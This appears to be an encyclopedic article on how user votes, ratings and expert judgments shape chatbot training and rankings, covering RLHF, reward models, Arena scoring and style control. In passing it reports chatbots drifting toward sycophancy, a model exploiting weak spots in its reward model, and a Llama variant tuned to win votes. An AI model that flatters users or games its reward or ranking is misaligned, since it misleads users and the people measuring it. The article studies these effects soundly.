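# Mass user preference and expert judgment in shaping AI model behavior

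## How do people's judgments get into a chatbot's behavior?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting what comes next in enormous collections of text. Prediction alone does not make a useful assistant, so companies then shape the model's manner and choices, relying heavily on people who judge which answers are better. Many of these people are ordinary users. Their votes, thumbs ratings and usage figures, combined across thousands or millions of people, form a mass preference signal. Others supply expert judgment, which is assessment by someone with relevant training, such as a domain specialist, a safety tester, or one of the staff who design a company's models.

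Users and experts can prefer different answers to the same question. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether Reno or Los Angeles is further west. One answer, which is correct, reads "Reno, by about a degree and a half of longitude." Another, three paragraphs long, names Los Angeles, explains that it is on the Pacific while Reno is inland in Nevada, and offers to plan a drive between them. Suppose also that most users prefer the long answer because it is friendly and matches what they already believe, and that few of them check a map. A geographer would pick the short one. If the company trains on the users' choices, its next model becomes more likely to give answers like the long one.

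The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people who label answers may reward a wrong answer for its confident tone, so their preferences do not establish which answers are correct.

### From raw text to a released product

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text and nobody rates its answers. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B Base after this stage, without further training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continues with the right name, then produces text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further after pretraining, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stops. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses this comparison to show how much of an assistant's behavior is learned after pretraining.

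The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example prompts paired with good answers and learns to reply instead of rambling. Human judgment enters through the people who write or approve the examples. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became standard, used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, while Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly written by other AI models.

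Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows. People compare answers to the same prompt. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human preferences and gives any answer a score. The chatbot then writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point, so that training looks for the chatbot $\pi$ that maximizes

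$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the chatbot as it was before this stage. The $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term measures how far the likely answers of the chatbot being trained differ from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. A smaller $\beta$ lets people's preferences change the model more.

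Much of the visible effect of preference training is on style. Lambert gives two example answers to a question about sleeping better. An early model's answer is one sentence about regular bedtimes, late caffeine and a dark room. The richer answer has headings, a numbered list for tonight, daily habits and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. For mathematics and some other tasks, developers now also use rewards that a program can verify without a rater. Preference training is still used for qualities that a program cannot easily check, such as tone, emphasis and how much to say.

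OpenAI described its training process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on an over-flattering update to its GPT-4o model. The reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's model specification (its written statement of how the model should behave), and whether users like them. OpenAI's staff choose how much weight each signal gets, and so how much users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and specialists' corrections influence the model.

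Developers then evaluate the finished candidate model again. OpenAI said in 2025 that it ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and that its own model designers had long conversations with the model that they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch. For the most capable models, people inside and outside the company also tried to break the safeguards, a practice known as red teaming. The last step was an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product and compares their reactions.

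A training signal changes the numbers inside the model, while a release signal only determines whether the public gets it. The distinction matters for tracing influence, but selecting which model to release also shapes behavior. If a company builds five variants and releases the one users like best, it ends up with a better-liked chatbot even if no user's vote enters the training data.

### Who judges, and who counts as an expert

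| Group | What they do | Where their judgment usually enters |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | Compare, rate or rewrite answers under written guidelines | Training |
| Product users | Tap a thumb or an emoji, choose between two answers, return or leave | Release tests, sometimes training |
| Arena voters | Choose between answers from two anonymous models on a public site | Public rankings, and companies' choice among unreleased variants |
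| Domain specialists | Write or mark answers in their field, or draw up a rubric (a written list of scoring criteria) | Training and evaluation |
| Safety testers | Try to provoke harmful answers | Release decisions, sometimes training |
| Company staff | Write the model specification, weigh the reward signals, try out candidates | Every stage |

Researchers use the word "expert" for very different people. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of Meta's AI assistant, contrasts ordinary users with "expert annotators", meaning raters trained on written guidelines. In *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the experts who rechecked a sample of public votes were Berkeley graduate students, who spent three to five minutes on each comparison and could use a search engine. OpenAI's internal experts are model designers who know the model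 specification well, and the company acknowledges that part of their job is taste. None of these groups is made up of specialists judging answers in their own field, such as cardiologists checking answers about heart drugs.

Trained raters also judge only what their guidelines cover. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's trained annotators ranked competing answers by how engaging they were, so their rankings did not measure accuracy.

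Paying people to compare responses is expensive. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, and he expects the buyer to discard a good part of the early batches. Users' clicks are a by-product of running the service, which is presumably part of their appeal. Developers also use AI models to compare responses and do not publish the mix, so it is unknown how much either kind of human choice contributes to the newest models.

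### How an arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena, a site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, collects pairwise votes on chatbot answers. A visitor enters any prompt, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the better answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad. Visitors who can't decide can keep chatting before they vote. The site shows the models' names after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count toward the ranking, and the site draws a new pair of models after each vote. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. Chiang and colleagues expected most of these users to be hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, so the votes probably reflect the preferences of a fairly narrow group.

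The votes arrive as scattered wins and losses between ever-changing pairs. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns them into one strength score for each chatbot. If chatbot $i$ has strength $p_i$ and chatbot $j$ has strength $p_j$, the chance that a voter prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}, \qquad \text{with } p_i = e^{r_i}.$$

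Leaderboards usually stretch the scores $r$ onto a scale like the Elo ratings of chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. With ratings $R$ on that scale the formula becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}.$$

Leaving ties aside, a chatbot rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them, since $10^{-100/400}$ is about 0.56 and $1/1.56$ is about 0.64. With a 10-point lead, which can separate neighbors near the top of a table, it wins about 51%.

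The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 500 points to every chatbot's score would not change the predictions, so a rating cannot show whether a chatbot's answers are good in absolute terms. The formula also gives each chatbot a single score, so a chatbot that wins on poetry and loses on code gets a score that averages the two.

Arena chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. It weights each vote in inverse proportion to how often the site shows that pair of models, so that frequent match-ups do not dominate. The calculation can also include terms for length and formatting, an adjustment known as style control.

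Companies can use the votes before the public knows a model exists. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, allows a developer to enter several unreleased variants under anonymous labels. Once a variant has enough votes for a stable rating (at least 1,000), Arena privately gives the developer the result. It also shares conversation data to help the developer improve its models, so one visit to the site can help choose a variant and later help train one. LMArena told its users that their preferences had already changed how models are trained and which ones get released, but the site sells evaluations to model developers and has a commercial interest in that claim.

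### The same formula trains a reward model

A reward model uses the Bradley–Terry equation with answers in place of chatbots. An annotator reads prompt $x$ and chooses answer $y_c$ over the rejected answer $y_r$. The reward model scores both, and the difference gives the probability of the annotator's choice:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

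Training should make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Maximizing a probability comes to the same thing as minimizing its negative logarithm, so each comparison contributes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the reward model scores both answers equally, it gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the model strongly to reverse the order. In the Reno example, an annotator who picks the long, wrong answer makes it $y_c$, and the loss falls as the reward model learns to score such answers higher. No term in the equation measures whether an answer is correct. Lambert notes that a chosen answer was only preferred to the alternative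 shown, and that sometimes both are wrong.

An Arena rating describes one finished chatbot, whereas a reward model can score any answer to any prompt, including vast numbers of answers that no person has read. This range makes reward models useful, but their scores for unread answers can be wrong. Nie and colleagues ran into this problem with version 12 of their character model. On prompts from real users, their reward model scored the new version's answers higher than the old one's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. In the live test, however, one measure of engagement hardly moved and the other fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to produce answers that scored well in areas where the reward model was unreliable. The team afterwards treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

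### Thumbs, hearts and A/B tests

A thumbs rating applies to a single answer, so developers cannot use it directly in the pairwise loss. They can instead train a model to predict whether an answer will earn a thumbs-up. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, inferred that OpenAI had done something similar with ChatGPT's thumbs data. Han and colleagues described in detail how they did it with the heart emoji that Meta's users can leave on a message. To test whether single ratings are good enough for this purpose, they kept one answer from each pair in a public set of paired comparisons and trained on what remained. Accuracy at ranking answers dropped by only 3%.

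Users left a heart on roughly one message in a thousand. The team trained a heart predictor on a million examples, then trained three versions of a chatbot. All three used weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and by 28% at the higher. The 28% rise amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score, which is based on paid annotators' comparisons, fell by about 4% and 16%. The heart predictor was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

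Some A/B tests collect no ratings, and the company instead infers approval from whether people keep talking to the chatbot. Nie and colleagues typically sent 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the old for a week. They measured how regularly people used the characters and how much use came from those who did. Seven of the eight versions released to the public improved on the baseline.

Nie and colleagues decided against using predicted thumbs-ups as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up when the chatbot answered in full but not when it asked a clarifying question, so the predictor favored wordy answers over questions. Users also gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, while saying thanks or good night, which led the predictor to favor flattery. The team instead used the predictions in a milder way, for rejection sampling, in which the chatbot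 drafts several answers, the scores rank them, and only the best goes into the next round of supervised fine-tuning. Annotators' comparisons remained the main training signal, and the team judged whether a version had succeeded by users' behavior. Han and colleagues, at the same company, had used hearts directly in the reward.

### What each judge can see

The person who asks a question knows what they want from the answer. Someone asking about Reno may need only the name of the city to settle a bet, or may be planning a trip and want three paragraphs. A geographer who sees only the prompt can't tell which, but does know the relevant longitudes. The user asked because they didn't know them, and unless they look them up, they have little to judge the reply by except its tone and plausibility. Berkeley graduate students had the same difficulty as the geographer when they rechecked Arena votes.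 Most of their disagreements with each other were over prompts with no single right answer, where the better reply depended on what the reader valued.

One reason to let the person who wrote a prompt judge the answers is that they know what they meant. But John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggests in a remark Lambert quotes that sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, probably results when the same person does both. He calls the choice of judge "important and understudied". A second person wouldn't know what the writer intended, and using one is awkward in a long conversation because somebody has to pick an answer before the next turn can begin.

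Usage figures show whether people come back, which neither the asker nor the expert reports, but they don't show why. Safety is even harder to judge from votes, and Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking measures helpfulness and leaves safety out. A dangerous answer that appears in one of 100,000 conversations hardly changes an average thumbs rating, so companies pay safety testers to look for such answers.

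## How often do ordinary voters and experts agree?

When an ordinary voter and an expert judge the same pair of answers, they pick the same one roughly three times in four. Two experts agree only somewhat more often. That much disagreement is a lot if a decision rests on one vote, but a public ranking averages thousands of votes, which removes some kinds of error but not others.

### Agreement on the same pair of answers

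Chiang and colleagues checked Arena's votes on a random sample of 160 battles, the site's word for a prompt with two competing answers. Each battle compared GPT-4-Turbo with a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, the Berkeley graduate students mentioned earlier, did not know which model had written which answer.

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar check on the part of Arena where users upload a picture and ask about it. Three experts, all PhD students, labeled each of 100 battles. In an older study of paid raters, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained freelance labelers to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, then made some of the same choices themselves for comparison.

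| Comparison | Voters or labelers with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | 72.8% and 77.8% (two experts) | 89.8% |
| Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% and 83.1% (two experts) | 79.4% |
| Chou and colleagues, ties excluded | 72% | 77% |
| Chou and colleagues, ties included | 56% | 59% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 77% | 73% |

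Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The samples are small enough that chance could move each rate by several percentage points.

The Berkeley figures also overstate how well the voters judged, because the match-ups were so lopsided. The students preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 83% to 89% of the battles. Leaving ties aside, someone who always voted for GPT-4-Turbo without reading the responses would have agreed with the students that often, which is more often than the actual voters did in any of the four comparisons.

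Statisticians correct for this with a measure such as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if each judge kept their usual leanings but chose without regard to the answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Against Llama-2-13B, voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time and the first student 89.4%, so $p_e$ is about $0.812 \times 0.894 + 0.188 \times 0.106 = 0.746$. They actually agreed 72.8% of the time, which puts kappa slightly below zero. The other three comparisons between voters and students come out at about 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and the two between students at 0.5 and 0.2. These values are rough, since some votes were ties, but they make the "72% to 83%" that Chiang and colleagues report look much less reassuring.

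Chou and colleagues sampled from every pairing of models, so a single strong model had less influence on the result. This makes their study better evidence that voters agree with graduate students almost as often as graduate students agree with each other (72% against 77%). Surge AI, which sells human-labeled data, reported much lower agreement, disagreeing with 52% of 500 Arena votes. That figure deserves little weight because Surge published no method and has a commercial interest in the answer.

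### Experts disagree too

Specialists disagree even when they take their time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.50 on law and regulation and 0.35 on the arts, perhaps because legal questions more often have a checkable answer.

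People don't reliably agree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer "much" better (74%) than when they had called it "slightly" better (59%). The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a voter who matches an expert 72% of the time may not have much room to improve.

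Much of the disagreement is over whether to call a tie. In the table above, agreement between voters and PhD students falls from 72% to 56% when ties are counted. The human judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) show a similar drop, from 81% to 63%. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports that in 63% of disagreements between two annotators, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner.

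Agreement also falls as the answers get closer in quality. OpenAI's least proficient labelers matched the researchers about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, while the best labelers reached about 85% on the easiest comparisons. An agreement rate therefore depends on both the judges and the answers they compared. When OpenAI's researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%.

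### Why a noisy vote can still give a sound ranking

Suppose that one of two answers really is better, and that each voter independently has a probability $p$ of choosing it. With an odd number $n$ of voters, the majority chooses correctly with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If each voter is right 60% of the time ($p$ = 60%), a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. The voters make many mistakes, but the mistakes are independent, so they mostly cancel.

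Now suppose the voters share a weakness that lowers each voter's chance of being right to 45%. They might, for example, prefer a friendly three-paragraph answer that wrongly puts Los Angeles further west than Reno. Adding voters then makes the majority less reliable, because it averages out random errors but not the shared bias. A majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time and a majority of 1,001 less than 0.1% of the time, so one voter picked at random would do better than either group.

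The same reasoning applies to a ranking of chatbots. Say that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of votes are coin flips, and that the remaining voters would give one chatbot a share $p$ of its battles against another. The site records a win rate of

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

A chatbot that would win 70% of careful votes wins 62% of all votes if two in five are random. It stays ahead because a chatbot whose win rate is above one half among careful votes also has a recorded win rate above one half. The site needs about three times as many votes to establish the smaller lead with the same confidence.

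In Chiang and colleagues' data, voters and students both preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B, but the voters preferred it less often. Their 81% win rate for GPT-4-Turbo corresponds to a lead of about 250 points on the Elo-like scale, while the students' 87% and 89% correspond to leads of about 330 and 370. Careless voting would narrow the lead in this way, but so could a mild shared bias in favor of the weaker model.

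A bias changes the order of a ranking only if it favors some models over others. If every chatbot flatters its users equally, the order stays the same, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores. But a chatbot that flatters more than the rest gets a boost in every battle, and more votes only make the wrong order look more certain. Votes planted to promote a particular model also act like a bias.

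Real crowds fall between the two cases. In the summarization study, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed 77% of the time. The majority would have reached about 81% if each labeler had an independent 72% chance of agreeing on every comparison. The actual gain was smaller, presumably because some comparisons were hard for everyone or because the labelers shared similar tastes.

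*What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, found a sharper contrast between individual and average ratings. On three qualities of a supportive reply, agreement between individual lay raters ranged from 0.08 to 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating at 0.41 to 0.53. One lay rater's scores were a very poor guide to another's, but averaging them recovered a fair part of the experts' judgment.

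### How far the rankings match

Chou and colleagues also compared whole rankings, one based on Bradley–Terry scores from 516 expert labels and the other on scores from public votes. The rank correlation was 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order. Since 516 labels are few for a ranking of this kind, some of the mismatch probably comes from noise in the experts' ranking.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) is the most direct test of the difference between single votes and rankings. It used 10,461 comparisons of answers from six models, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed with each other on half of them. To avoid breaking ties, Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups still gave different labels on 23.6% of these, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. These were the easier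 cases, so the groups probably pick opposite winners more often on the rest.

Even so, the crowd's labels and the experts' labels ranked the six models in the same order. Jha warns against reading much into this. Switching between the two sets of labels typically changed a model's win rate by about two percentage points. The two closest models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of switching ranks, though they did not. If ten models were spread over the same range of win rates, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing rank, and with twenty it would be almost certain.

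Crowds and experts will probably agree about models that are ranked far apart and disagree about some that are ranked close together. People often care about these close comparisons on a public arena, where a company may advertise a lead of a few points.

Training differs because a reward model learns from individual comparisons. Jha suspects that disagreements between crowds and experts carry over into training, but did not test this. The summarization study gives some reason to think that random mistakes do little harm in training. OpenAI's researchers found that their reward model became less accurate when they discarded labels that labelers were less sure of, and that dropping the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help. A shared bias, like the one in the Reno example, can still do harm.

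### Do pairwise choices find the most accurate model?

Agreement with experts is a stand-in for being right. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) used questions with known answers to test whether a ranking built from pairwise choices would match a ranking by accuracy. Language models made all the choices, so the experiment tests the method of comparing and aggregating rather than the judgment of human voters.

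The study used five standard benchmarks: MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (difficult exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), SimpleQA (questions with short factual answers) and BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks). It removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out an answer, then ranked 10 to 27 models by accuracy on each benchmark. Next, a judge model compared two answers at a time, without the answer key, and picked the one it judged more likely to be correct. The study used 5,000 to 115,000 of these choices per benchmark to produce a Bradley–Terry ranking.

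The two rankings were close when gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, was the judge. On four of the benchmarks, 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order, compared with the half expected from a random ranking.

On SimpleQA, the judge's pairwise choices put 20% of pairs in the wrong order. This is arguably the more impressive result, because the judge could answer only 4.9% of those questions itself. When Remeli and Hardt instead had it mark each answer right or wrong, 38% of pairs were in the wrong order. A judge that doesn't know the answer may still recognize which of two attempts is more plausible. However, pairwise choices did not work with every weak judge. When phi-4, a small Microsoft model, made them on SimpleQA, about 42% of pairs were in the wrong order, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

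In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not have decided the choice. A ranking built from these comparisons alone still put only 16% of pairs in the wrong order on average, compared with 10% when Remeli and Hardt used all the comparisons.

They attributed part of this to what they call echo, where a model gives its final answer and then keeps going, repeating itself or inventing further questions. Models that echo also tend to be less accurate. To test whether echo itself affected the judge, they took 500 pairs of answers from BIG-Bench Hard and added repeated text to one answer or the other. OpenAI's o3, the judge in this test, originally preferred the first answer 65% of the time. That fell to 29% when the first answer echoed and rose to 81% when the second one did. Where exactly one of the two answers was correct, the echo made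 no detectable difference.

The judge was therefore relying on a superficial cue that happened to favor the more accurate model. Adjusting for length, formatting and a judge's preference for models from its own family changed the rankings only slightly. A shared habit of judging by appearance doesn't distort a ranking as long as the better-looking answers come from the more accurate models. A developer could break that link by training a model to end its answers cleanly without making it more accurate. Remeli and Hardt did not test models built to win comparisons.

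They also dropped models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, which makes the models easier to rank correctly. But on GSM8K, including those models raised the share of misordered pairs only from about 7% to 9%.

Remeli and Hardt established that pairwise votes can recover an accuracy ranking when the judges are trying to find the correct answer, but this result does not carry over directly to human votes. The judge had instructions to look for correctness, whereas an Arena voter can choose the answer that was more fun to read. Many Arena prompts have no correct answer. Language models also choose differently from people. The three that Jha tested matched the crowdworkers' majority label on only 47% to 54% of comparisons, and the experts' on even fewer.

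### Users' standards rise while their rankings hold

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined whether voters' judgments change when the models stay the same. They collected 1,260,967 Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of unchanged models. Each model was either a dated version that its company promises not to alter or one whose weights are public. If the verdicts on such a pair shift, the cause must be the voters, their prompts or the site.

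For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1% overall, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least fifty votes in each of 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% for those pairs combined.

Harder prompts do not seem to explain the trend. Controlling for language, subject and difficulty barely changed it, and it was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts with a single reply. It also appeared within the periods between changes to the site's design. Each voter in the public log has a code based on their network address, which let Chen and colleagues roughly follow individuals. The same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote than people who had arrived earlier.

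Voters' relative preferences were much steadier. In 2024, when people cast 92% of the votes, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, but the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. This stability applies only to the later period, because the stronger model's share had fallen in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes.

The log can't show whether voters raised their standards or got better at spotting flaws. It also ends in August 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. In Chen and colleagues' explanation, people judge a chatbot against the others they have used, so one that stays the same seems to get worse.

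### What this means for thumbs and votes

With a thumbs rating, as with the "both are bad" button, the user judges whether an answer is good enough, not which of two is better. Chen and colleagues' result suggests some caution in reading thumbs ratings, although they did not study them. If a chatbot's thumbs-up rate falls over six months, the chatbot may have become worse, or its users may have tried something better. A company that trains on several years of thumbs ratings mixes answers that users held to different standards.

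People also use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgments of aesthetic quality, one annotator's average score was 2.30 out of 5 and another's was 3.65. Some gave extreme scores 10% of the time and others up to 81%. Their rankings were more consistent when they compared two items than when they scored items individually. People comparing two items don't have to agree on what counts as a 4 or deserves a thumbs-up.

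Companies can remove much of the drift by collecting ratings of two versions over the same period, as in an A/B test, since rising standards affect both. Continuing to collect ratings of an old, unchanged model also helps. Chen and colleagues tried this with 18 unchanged models, 17 of which had seemed to be getting significantly worse. After they subtracted the monthly changes measured on other models, the average trend shrank from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

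Pairwise votes have the opposite weakness, because they don't show whether either answer was good. Chen and colleagues' ratings count "both are bad" as half a win for each model, so a complaint about both answers has the same effect as praise for both. Models on Arena improved greatly between May 2023 and August 2024, and an average one from the end of that period would have been expected to score about 78% against an average one from the start. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often as before, 19.4% of the time at the start and 20.6% at the end.

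## Do voters reward length and formatting?

Voters on public arenas tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. The preference is mild and usually shifts an otherwise even vote by a few percentage points. But some chatbots format much more than others, so adjusting for style can move a chatbot dozens of places in a ranking. Whether voters are making a mistake is less clear, since a well-organized answer may be better.

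### How style control works

Chatbots format their answers with markdown, plain-text marks that a chat window displays as headings, bold text and lists. *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, explains how the site estimates how much length and markdown influence its votes.

The method starts by measuring four things in each answer: its length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature $f$, it takes the difference between answers A and B as a share of their total:

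$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}.$$

Two answers of 500 and 520 tokens have the same 20-token gap as two answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but the first pair differs by about 0.02 on this measure and the second by 0.33. LMSYS then rescales each difference by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between battles, to put the four features on a common scale.

The next step adds the rescaled differences, $z_1$ to $z_4$, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

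$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big).$$

The $r$ terms are the chatbots' strength scores, as before, and each style coefficient $\gamma$ measures how much a difference in that feature shifts the vote. A computer finds the scores and coefficients that together make the recorded votes most probable. It can separate strength from style because the same chatbot is sometimes wordier than its opponent and sometimes briefer. If chatbots win more often when they are wordier, the length coefficient is positive.

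The new $r$ values are the adjusted scores. They predict how often each chatbot would win if the two answers matched in length and formatting, because every $z$ would then be zero. Suppose a chatbot wins 58% of its votes against a rival, and its answers are typically longer by one standard deviation. Its raw lead is $\ln(0.58/0.42)$, or about 0.32. If the length coefficient is 0.25, the adjustment reduces that lead to 0.07, which corresponds to 52% of the votes.

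### What Arena found in 2024

Length mattered most. With all four features in the calculation, LMSYS found coefficients of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. The length coefficient multiplies the odds of winning by $e^{0.249}$, or 1.28, so an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of otherwise even contests. For bold text the figure is 50.5%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficients rose to 0.111 for lists and 0.056 for bold text. Long answers tend to have more of both, so these higher coefficients included some of the effect of length.

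The adjustment lowered the rankings of two small models that had been doing surprisingly well. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first.

The site later tried adding emotional tone and emoji to the features that style control adjusts for. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that Claude 3.7 rose as a result, while Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 model fell. Meta had customized the Llama model to appeal to human voters, according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025). Arena still uses style control, and its public data for July 2026 include both raw and style-controlled text rankings. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) compared both with rankings from a French arena.

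Voters on a rival leaderboard also favored longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes comparisons that pop up while people use the company's chat application. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its competitor won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These are raw win rates, so they also reflect any tendency of better models to write more.

### 137,000 French votes

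France's culture ministry and its digital directorate run the French arena, Compar:IA. Zilinskas, who works for the site, and two colleagues at Université Paris Dauphine analyzed 137,293 French-language votes that named a winner. About 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, so the team measured only the text the voter could have seen when choosing.

The main formatting analysis covers 137,113 of these votes and 116 models. A fuller analysis of 127,092 votes adds length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its competitor. All three columns control for which chatbot wrote each answer.

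| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (could be chance) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (could be chance) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

These percentages apply to odds, so they look larger than the change in votes. In an even contest the odds are 1 to 1. Raising them by 19% makes them 1.19 to 1, and the chance of winning becomes $1.19/2.19$, or about 54%. The 11% figure for bold text in the fuller analysis corresponds to a 52.6% chance of winning, and the 8.3% figure for length to a 52.0% chance.

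On the Elo-like scale, a rise in win rate from 50% to 54% equals $400 \log_{10} 1.19$, or about 30 points. That can be enough to move a chatbot above its closest rivals if it habitually uses more bold text than they do.

The estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to appear together. An answer with headers usually has bold text and lists too, and is usually longer, so the estimate for a feature tested alone also reflects the effects of the others. Even the last column doesn't fully separate them. When Zilinskas and colleagues added length to the formatting features, it had the largest coefficient of any feature, much as it had in Arena's data, but that coefficient shrank when they added the language measures. One of these is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which falls automatically as a text gets longer and so absorbs some of the effect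 of length. The 8.3% therefore probably underestimates how much voters like longer answers. The Arena and Compar:IA coefficients also aren't directly comparable, since LMSYS measured relative differences and the French team measured absolute ones.

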